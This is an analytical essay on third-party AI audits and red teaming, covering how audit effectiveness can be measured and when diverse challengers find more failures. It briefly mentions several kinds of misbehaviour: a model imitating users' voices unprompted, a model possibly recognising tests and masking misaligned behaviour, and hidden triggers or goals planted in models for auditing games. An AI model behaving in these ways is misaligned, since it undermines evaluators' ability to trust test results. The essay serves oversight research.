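# Third-party AI audits: does the diversity or the number of external challengers make them effective?

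## What is a third-party AI audit, and how can one tell whether it worked?

A third-party AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer. Before releasing a model, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic measure what it can do, look for harmful behaviour and try to break their own safeguards. Outside auditors do much of the same work. They may find failures that the developer's staff missed, and the public has more reason to believe people who did not build the product. It is less clear what makes these audits succeed. A developer could try inviting more auditors, choosing auditors who differ more from its own staff and from one another, paying them differently, or giving them more access.

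In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) reports that she and her team reviewed hundreds of assessment efforts and found that people use "audit", "red teaming" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. She sorts these efforts by scope, from an open-ended search for any harm to the measurement of a single number, and by independence, from the developer's own team to outsiders with no contract. Red teaming, a narrower term, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to learn how it can. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus in the field on even red teaming's scope, structure or assessment criteria. An external challenger, the broadest term, is any person, team or AI agent outside the developer that looks for failures in its systems or its safety claims.

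### The forms of outside challenge

In commissioned red teaming, the developer picks the challengers, decides which version of the model they see, writes their instructions and collects their findings. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI has worked this way since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Their best example comes from GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. Red teamers discovered that it would sometimes imitate the user's voice in its replies without being asked to.

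Government institutes test models too, usually by agreement with the company. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested its biological and cyber capabilities and tried to bypass its safeguards.

Almost anyone can enter a public competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by over 100 experts, mentions one that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a leading model break its own company's policies. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for every valid flaw they report. Software companies have long made such offers, and Ahmad and colleagues cite a version for algorithms, Twitter's 2021 bounty challenge, which was a one-off contest for evidence of bias in how the site cropped images.

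Some outsiders assess a company's argument about risk but do not run attacks themselves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion. It later did the same for a section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report. The newest form of audit is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), announced that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI.

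These people do different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes outsiders who check the developer's own tests and reasoning, outsiders who run tests of their own design, and outsiders who provide the developer with expertise or extra labor. What counts as success depends on the job. A reviewer who reads test results without using the model can catch a bad inference but is unlikely to discover a new way to break the model. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit of one bias metric. Bogen similarly argues that this audit is good for comparing companies but poor at finding a kind of discrimination that nobody has thought to measure.

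### Found, reported, believed, fixed

An audit meant to uncover failures is effective only if somebody finds a serious one and reports it to people who can act on it, and those people believe the report and fix the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that challengers find 80% of the serious failures in a system, report 90% of what they find, and persuade the developer in 70% of those cases, and that the developer fixes 60% of the failures it accepts. The audit then removes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%, of the serious failures. Better challengers who find 90% would raise that to 34%. With the original challengers, a developer that fixed 70% of the failures it accepted would raise it to 35%.

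In the GPT-4o case, the red teamers documented the voice copying, and OpenAI used their data to build both a safeguard and an automated test that detects when the model departs from its preset voices. This is OpenAI's own account of an example it chose, so it shows that red teamers' findings can lead to safeguards and tests, but not how often they do.

In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the audit worked. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared a set of red-teaming exercises and found that they had uncovered many problems, but that accounts of what anyone did about them were often vague or missing. Bogen describes assessors who identified an issue and a developer who found it interesting but went ahead anyway. A correct finding may also fall outside existing policies. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff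 must work out which examples an existing policy covers and, where none applies, decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

When an audit reviews a risk report, deciding what counts as a fix takes some care. METR objected to several parts of the reasoning in Anthropic's sabotage report. Its main disagreement concerned the tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intends. METR thought the results might be too reassuring if the model could tell it was being tested. About three weeks after the first version, Anthropic sent a revised one that reflected the criticism, and METR reviewed that too. A better-argued document does not by itself make the model safer, though it may lead to decisions that do.

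METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. An audit that ends in agreement can be a success if the developer was right. But challengers who missed something may also agree with the developer or report no findings, so the result alone doesn't show whether the audit worked.

### Why a count of findings misleads

The number of reports is a poor measure for comparing two audits because several reports can describe the same flaw. Suppose one team files 50 reports, 40 of which are rewordings of a single trick, and another files 12 reports of 12 different flaws. The first team has found at most 11 flaws, one fewer than the second. Bengio and colleagues call the 60,000 successful attacks from the public competition diverse, but these too could exploit a far smaller number of distinct weaknesses, which are what the developer has to fix.

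A raw count also gives trivial and serious findings the same weight, so a hundred instances of mild rudeness count for more than one reliable way to get instructions for a weapon. OpenAI asks its red teamers to assign a risk level to each finding, which helps, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders and the company may differ on what counts as safe.

Researchers often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that produce a forbidden result. This measures how easily particular attacks work, but not coverage, which is the share of the system's weaknesses that the testers reached. Suppose a model has ten distinct weaknesses. A team that tests only one of them and gets through in 90 of 100 attempts has a success rate of 90% and coverage of 10%. If another team makes 100 attempts on each of the ten and gets through once on each, its success rate is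 only 1%, but its coverage is 100%.

Bengio and colleagues note that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, and that developers need specific examples of a failure to train a model against it. The rate will therefore probably fall first for the kinds of attack that someone has already reported, and it could keep falling while an untried attack works as well as ever.

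### Estimating what everyone missed

An audit's results don't show the failures it missed. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating an absence of findings as evidence of safety, because bugs frequently evade detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave much the same warning two years earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities but adds that red teams sometimes fail to identify them. These statements are surely right, but comparing two ways of putting a team together requires a rate, which "frequently" and "sometimes" don't provide.

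A problem that an audit missed usually comes to light only when someone looks again. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR mentioned some low-severity misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's own assessment had not caught, and took them as a sign that similar ones might still be undetected. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In effect, public use had served as another round of testing, which is a risky way to find missed problems because by then they can do harm.

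Seeding gives an estimate sooner. Someone plants flaws in the system and counts how many the challengers find. If they find 12 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 60%. If they also report 30 real flaws, the estimated number of real flaws is 30 / 0.6 = 50, which leaves 20 hidden. The estimate depends on the planted flaws being about as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted flaws are easier to find, the detection rate will be too high and the estimate of hidden flaws too low.

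The warning from Bengio and colleagues about undetected bugs is based on a seeding experiment. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) trained hidden triggers into an image-recognition network, then tested whether tools for inspecting networks could help people find them. Because the experimenters knew what they had planted, they could tell a missed trigger from the absence of one. However, the detection rates for image recognition may not carry over to a team of people questioning a chatbot. Researchers call it an auditing game when teams compete to uncover a hidden goal or habit planted in a model.

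Capture-recapture requires no planting. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a later catch carries the mark. For an audit, two teams search the same system separately and then compare lists. Say team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. Team B has found 10 of A's 20 flaws, or half. If B is no better at finding A's flaws than at finding flaws in general, then B's 15 must also be about half of the total. In one line:

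estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 distinct flaws, so about 5 have escaped both teams. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the teams had shared 8 flaws instead of 10, the estimated total would have been 37 or 38 instead of 30.

The formula assumes that the two teams search independently. Teams with the same training and tools tend to look in the same places, so B is more likely to find a flaw that A found than one that A missed. This increases the overlap between their lists, and dividing by a larger overlap gives a smaller total. Suppose the system has 60 flaws, 30 of which appear only in a language that nobody on either team speaks. Independent teams with lists of 20 and 15 would have shared about 5 flaws, and the formula would have given 60. The actual teams, both searching the same half of the system, share 10, so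 the formula gives 30. This estimate leaves out the flaws that neither team could find, and sending in a third team of the same kind would not reveal the error. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that repeating a red-teaming exercise does not necessarily widen its coverage if the approach to assembling the team stays the same.

The method can also overestimate the total. If team A tests cybersecurity and team B tests biology, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the formula will give an enormous total only because they divided the work. The method therefore needs teams that search the same areas without consulting each other, a referee who can decide when two differently worded reports describe the same flaw, and complete lists of findings. Feffer and colleagues found that neither the findings nor the costs were fully reported for a number of the exercises they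 studied. Without that information, an outsider cannot do the calculation or tell which team was better value.

### Four things that could make the difference

Several features of an audit could affect the share of failures that challengers find, or what happens to a failure after they find it. Head count is the number of challengers per system. Diversity is how much they differ in skill (training, profession, tools, search method) or in background (language, culture, gender, age or other social position). Incentives depend on who chooses the challengers, who pays them, and what they stand to gain or lose by reporting a failure. Access is what they may see, whom they may talk to and how long they have.

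Bengio and colleagues conclude that a red team's results, including which risks it covers, can depend significantly on the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Composition concerns diversity, whereas extra rounds allow more attempts, much as extra people would. As an example of composition's effect, Feffer and colleagues say that subject experts may find different problems from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They drew this from separate exercises with different models and aims, so the difference may not be due to who did the testing.

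Developers choose teams to match the risks that concern them. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own when it assembled a team for GPT-4. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and biased images. This is sensible, but a team chosen this way will probably find more of the problems the developer already had in mind. Part of Ahmad and colleagues' reply is that outside experts broaden the areas of testing once they start work.

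In practice the four factors usually change together. An open competition brings in more people, with more languages and tools, who work for prizes and can usually examine only the finished product. A commissioned team is smaller, is paid a fee and may see an early version of the model. If one finds more than the other, it is impossible to tell from the result alone which difference was responsible. No published trial appears to have varied head count and diversity separately in an audit of an AI system. The evidence has to be pieced together from records of red teaming, software security, financial and environmental auditing, and research on how organisations handle criticism.

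## Why do developers miss or dismiss failures that outsiders see?

An AI company's staff know their model better than outsiders do because they have its training data, its earlier versions and the results of months of testing. This knowledge helps them find many failures, but it also leads them to look where they expect failures. They may dismiss a failure that someone else finds elsewhere because a launch is days away, or because they have lived with similar problems for so long that one more doesn't alarm them.

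### How insiders overlook failures

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. One researcher they interviewed said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look mainly for bugs that follow from the training. According to this researcher, that makes them less creative and leads them to try attacks the developers have already defended against.

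Knowing what a product is for can narrow the search too. One interviewee worked on a therapy chatbot whose developers had consulted psychologists. The psychological questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when they received them from a chatbot. Another interviewee, an expert testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Although he was an outsider, the list confined him to failures that its compilers had already thought of.

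People with the same training also tend to make the same assumptions about what kind of problem they face. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) gives the example of the prize that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to determine longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. The practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, so adding more astronomers to the search would probably not have helped.

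Sometimes nobody recognises a failure because each person knows only part of it. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three people four job candidates to choose from. Each member had some of the relevant facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same weaker candidate hardly ever succeeded, presumably because they already agreed and saw little need to share what they knew. A company whose departments all believe a model is ready for release is in much the same position.

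Launch pressure makes failures harder to admit. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teaming that began only after developers had finished building the software, and four described it happening just before release. By then, acknowledging a flaw in the basic design means rebuilding part of the product and delaying its release. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and makeup mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to look beyond the worst offender.

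Sociologist Diane Vaughan found that schedule pressure only partly explained the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets had a known problem with their O-rings, the rubber seals between sections. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and that NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalization of deviance. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her 1996 book, adds that parts of NASA kept knowledge to themselves and that staff played down or explained away unwelcome test results.

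A safe flight is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence when disasters are rare. The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger was lost on the 25th launch. Even if every flight had carried a 1-in-20 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 29% chance (0.95^24) of 24 safe flights in a row. An AI developer that has released several models without a catastrophe should be similarly cautious about concluding that the next one is safe, particularly if it is more capable.

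According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the usual explanation for the launch before Vaughan's book was groupthink, in which members of a group become overconfident and suppress their doubts. A dissenter in the room might have been enough to counter that, but if NASA's standards had slipped over several years, as Vaughan argued, it needed someone who had not taken part in the earlier decisions to ask why it tolerated the O-ring problem at all.

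### Do outsiders find different failures?

The most direct comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 years of security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and over ten years of reports on Firefox. The researchers used email addresses, comments and other records to identify who sent each report. They counted 12,221 external and 13,137 internal reports for Chromium, and 1,837 external and 4,229 internal reports for Firefox.

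The external and internal reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, the part of the browser affected, the severity, the programming language and whether the flaw was in a publicly released version. In Chromium, the most common type of weakness in internal reports was a program reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it (32.5% of the total), while in external reports it was a program using memory it had already freed. In Firefox, the same type of weakness was the most common in both groups.

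Some of this difference probably comes from where people looked. About 79% of the external reports on Chromium concerned released versions, compared with 50% of the internal ones. The internal reports also include flaws that the companies' automated tools found. The study therefore can't separate the effect of outsiders thinking differently from the effect of their working on different versions with different tools. With thousands of reports, even a modest difference can also be statistically significant. Still, the external reports were a useful complement for the companies, whatever the reason for the difference.

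Atefi and colleagues also found that, in released versions of either browser, fewer than one in ten vulnerabilities were reported by more than one person. This suggests that newcomers had plenty left to find, although a patch often removed the flaw before anyone else had much time to report it.

Real attackers are outsiders too, but the flaws they exploited differed in some ways from those that bounty hunters reported. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had used. All of those in Chromium affected released versions, compared with about four-fifths of the external reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, which featured in relatively few external reports. Atefi and colleagues warn against generalising from such small numbers. But the differences suggest that a company can't assume outsiders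 will search as an attacker would just because they don't work for it.

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied whether coming from a different field helps people solve scientific problems. They examined 166 problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offered prizes for solutions. The companies' own laboratories had failed to solve these problems, but outsiders solved 49 of them, or about 30%. They then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 usable responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated the distance between the problem and their own expertise from 1 to 7, and the odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each additional point of distance.

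This effect is small, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out entries by teams. Respondents judged their own distance from the problem, and companies may have favoured solutions that looked unlike their own failed attempts. Effort also mattered, with winners reporting about 112 hours spent on their solutions, compared with 33 for everyone else.

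The companies had posted problems their own specialists had already failed to solve, which may have given people from other fields an advantage. External challengers are often in a similar position, since they usually arrive after the developer has done its own testing. But an InnoCentive problem came with a clear statement of what would count as a solution. An AI auditor has to find the problem first, so outsiders may not have the same advantage in audits.

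Corporate fraud differs from both because somebody inside the company usually knows about it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first set off the revelations. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. They then excluded the cases that the companies' own governance had exposed, which left 152.

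No single kind of challenger would have been enough to expose all of these. Employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, while journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for detecting securities fraud, exposed only 7%.

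However, the study doesn't show that distance from the company helps. Dyck and colleagues counted employees as external because they were outside the formal corporate governance system, but employees had inside information. Access to such information raised by 15 percentage points the chance that a given type of person would expose a fraud, although the effect disappeared when the researchers gave larger frauds more weight. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that companies stopped early, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all frauds each group would catch.

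It does help explain why a company's leaders may not hear about a failure that their own staff have seen. Of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities as a result. Other employees may have known just as much and kept quiet.

### Real and assigned disagreement

Organisations have often tried to get around this reluctance by making disagreement part of somebody's job. After its analysts failed to anticipate the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side"), as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recounts. Similarly, a company with an in-house red team pays some of its staff to attack a model that their colleagues built.

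Psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned disagreement works as well as real disagreement. In one experiment, which she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some groups, another person argued for a high one. Participants either believed this person was sincere or knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had scripted the arguments, so they were identical in both cases.

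The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. A later experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The genuine dissenter was more effective than all three, judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions that people came up with. Even a devil's advocate who believed the argument was less effective, apparently because everyone knew that somebody had assigned it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

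Experienced staff seem to react similarly. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups began in agreement and others divided, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far the groups favoured information that supported their preferred option. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and people's confidence in their choice was an important reason why.

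Assigned dissent still has some value. In a review of their research, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that it reduced the bias, though by less than genuine disagreement. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) found that groups had less of a tendency to keep putting money into a losing choice when they had real differences of opinion and also used a devil's advocate. A formal role may give people who already disagree a better chance to say so.

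If an in-house red teamer finds a prompt that gets weapon instructions out of a model, the prompt works whether or not she believes the model is dangerous. Whether she believes her own objections matters more when the question calls for judgement, such as whether a safety test is good enough or whether the remaining risk is low, because colleagues may discount those objections as part of her job. She may also give up the search sooner if she privately thinks the model is safe.

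A company could therefore recruit red teamers who already have doubts about the product and let them decide what to test. Hiring outsiders is not enough, because a contractor who works through the developer's checklist may be playing a role as much as any employee. These experiments involved small groups making decisions in a laboratory, so they provide little evidence about how colleagues treat a red team after working with it for a year.

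### What happens to a finding

Even a successful attack may not persuade a company to fix anything. One contractor told Ren and colleagues that his team, while testing weather-prediction software, broke into the system behind it and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The team also generated fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might help promote the product on social media, but they later grew furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. According to the contractor, the flaw was in the system's basic architecture and the defenders could not fix it.

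This is one anonymous person's account, and the managers might tell it differently. But another contractor described similar pressure. On the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. On a government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system. A few more red teamers might have helped there, even if they had found nothing new, by making the others harder to dismiss. We can't tell from the 17 interviews how common such treatment is, especially since Ren and colleagues found some interviewees through earlier ones, and more than half of all interviewees had under a year's experience.

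The Challenger disaster is a much better documented case of a correct warning that failed to change a decision. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the outside company that built the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could endanger the O-rings (Hond, 2025, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). The forecast was for 22°F (−5.5°C), and 34 people in three locations discussed it by telephone conference (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The engineers didn't have enough data to convince NASA's managers that flying was unsafe, and the launch went ahead.

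These engineers were outsiders to NASA who knew the boosters well, but they could not prove that the launch was unsafe. If NASA had instead demanded proof that it was safe to fly in such cold weather, the same shortage of data would have been a reason to wait. An AI developer also has to choose between requiring proof of danger and requiring proof of safety whenever an outsider raises a plausible concern shortly before a release and there is no time to settle it.

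METR had more success when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

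Besides criticizing the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, when AI could speed up research considerably, and perhaps dangerously, before reaching that point. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations since the model's release had indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key fields, and no one had publicly reported the model automating one.

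METR then published a second review, covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version, so its objections seem to have led Anthropic to rework the argument, as they had with the earlier report on sabotage. METR had two advantages that the contractor testing the weather software lacked: revising a report is much easier than postponing a launch or redesigning a product, and METR published its criticisms where customers and regulators could read them.

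## What does one more challenger add in theory, and when does a different one add more?

Suppose that every challenger has the same probability p of finding any given failure, and that they all work separately. One challenger misses a failure with probability 1 − p, so n challengers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of failures that at least one of them finds is

share found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

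If p is 0.3, one challenger finds 30% of the failures, five together find 83% and ten find 97%. Each new challenger adds less than the one before, because the others have already found much of what the new one finds. But a developer that kept hiring would soon have a nearly complete list of the failures, and would have no reason to care whether the challengers differed.

This is too hopeful when some failures are much harder to find than others. Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures. Of these, 60 involve tricks with code and file access, and a security specialist finds each of them with probability 0.5. The other 40 appear only in long conversations with people in distress, and the specialist finds each of those with probability 0.02. One specialist therefore finds about 31 failures on average. With p = 0.308, the formula gives 84 failures for five specialists and 97 for ten. The correct calculation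 treats the two groups of failures separately:

five specialists: 60 × (1 − 0.5^5) + 40 × (1 − 0.98^5) ≈ 62

ten specialists: 60 × (1 − 0.5^10) + 40 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 67

Doubling the team from five specialists to ten finds only about five more failures, because the first five already find nearly all of the security failures and the next five are no better than the first at finding the rest. It would take about 130 specialists to find 97 failures.

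### Why people who work separately miss the same things

The theory of adding challengers comes from attempts to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that a system with three versions still works when one of them makes a mistake. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

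*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how often separately written programs fail on the same input. The model implies that when some inputs are harder to handle than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same reasoning to people searching one program for faults, which is much closer to an audit.

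Let q be the probability that a challenger of a certain kind misses a particular failure. Two challengers of that kind, working separately, both miss it with probability q × q. To get the share of all failures that both miss, average q² over the failures. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

chance that both miss = (mean miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

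As an extreme case, suppose half of the failures are so obvious that everyone finds them and the other half so obscure that nobody does. The mean miss rate is 0.5, so if two challengers' misses were independent, both would miss 25% of the failures. Instead, both miss 50%, and the second challenger finds nothing the first didn't. For the security specialists, the mean miss rate is 0.692 and the variance is 0.055. A pair of them misses about 53% of the failures, compared with 48% if their misses were independent.

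A variance can't be negative, so assuming independence never overstates the share of failures that two challengers of the same kind will both miss, and usually understates it. The assumption is exact only if every failure is equally hard to find, and Littlewood and colleagues are certain that this isn't true of any real search method. When one challenger misses a failure, that suggests the failure is hard to find, so the next challenger will probably miss it too.

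In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson ran a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

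Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If each program had failed just as often but independently of the others, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

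Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, all of the shared faults involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience in this type of programming shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that ordinary debugging removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. In either case, a developer can't make challengers' misses independent just by keeping them apart or recruiting them from different places.

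The experiment has limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. The task also differs from auditing, because the students wrote programs and auditors search for faults. Still, someone who forgets the 180-degree case when writing a program could easily forget to test for it. AI models used as challengers could also share mistakes.

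### Adding a different kind of challenger

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that people develop by different methods. In an audit, the equivalent is a pair of challengers, A and B, who find different failures hard. The chance that both miss a failure is now

chance that both miss = (A's mean miss rate × B's mean miss rate) + covariance

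The covariance is positive if failures that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B too, and negative if A tends to find what B misses.

If A and B are equally skilled on average, the product of their mean miss rates equals the square in the earlier formula, so the mixed pair beats two challengers of A's kind whenever the covariance is smaller than the variance of A's miss rate. This condition is fairly easy to meet. A and B can struggle with many of the same failures, as long as their difficulties don't match too closely. If their miss rates also have the same variance, the mixed pair can't do worse than two challengers of one kind, and it ties with them only if both kinds find exactly the same failures hard.

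Littlewood and colleagues applied the formulas to data from an experiment with railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to look for faults by reading code and half by running tests. The students then examined two simulated programs, each seeded with eight faults based on ones from real signalling projects. After exclusions, the data covered 27 code readers and 36 testers.

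In the second program, the code readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%, but the two groups often missed different ones. One fault was missed by 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the code readers and 28% of the testers. According to the formulas, two code readers would together miss 25.3% of the faults, two testers would miss 32.9%, and one of each would miss 17.9%. The mixed pair would miss even fewer than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent, because the covariance was negative, meaning that the faults one group missed more often tended to be those the other missed less often.

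In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair would still have done best, missing 19.9% of the faults, compared with 23.5% for two code readers and 28.2% for two testers. These figures are calculated from individual results, since the students didn't work in pairs, and they rest on only 16 faults. But the experiment shows that combining two methods can catch more faults even when the people using them are all computer science students.

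Littlewood and colleagues show that, with more than two methods, spreading the effort as evenly as possible is best if the methods are equally effective both alone and in the corresponding combinations. An auditor with five searches and three such methods should therefore split the searches two, two and one rather than three, one and one. The reasoning also applies when some faults matter more than others. Littlewood and colleagues weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and an auditor could weight failures by severity in the same way.

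To use the formulas in advance, a developer needs some idea of what each kind of challenger tends to miss. It can't know the miss rates for undiscovered failures, but it could estimate rates for broad types of failure from past audits or audits with deliberately planted failures. In the railway experiment, Littlewood and colleagues divided the faults into two types and used the average miss rate for each. They estimated that a code reader and a tester would both miss 18.8% of the faults, close to the 18.9% calculated fault by fault. For two people using the same method, this approach underestimated the share both would miss, because it ignored differences in difficulty within each type.

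### Different and worse

Often the choice is between another specialist and someone who is different but less skilled. The two formulas can be rearranged to show when the mixed pair still beats two of A's kind:

A's mean miss rate × (B's mean miss rate − A's mean miss rate) < variance − covariance

The left side is the cost of choosing someone weaker, and the right side is the benefit of choosing someone with different blind spots.

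Suppose the chatbot's developer can hire counsellors, whose strengths are the reverse of the security specialists'. A counsellor finds each of the 40 conversational failures with probability 0.5 and each of the 60 security failures with probability 0.02, so a counsellor finds about 21 failures on average, compared with a specialist's 31. In the inequality, the loss is about 0.07 and the gain about 0.11, so a specialist and a counsellor together find more failures on average than two specialists. The difference is much larger for bigger teams.

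| Team | Failures found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 specialists | 62 |
| 10 specialists | 67 |
| 5 specialists and 5 counsellors | 97 |
| 5 specialists and 5 people who find every failure with probability 0.02 | 66 |

The people in the last row don't share the specialists' weakness at finding one type of failure. But they are so poor at finding failures of any type that the developer would have done slightly better to hire five more specialists.

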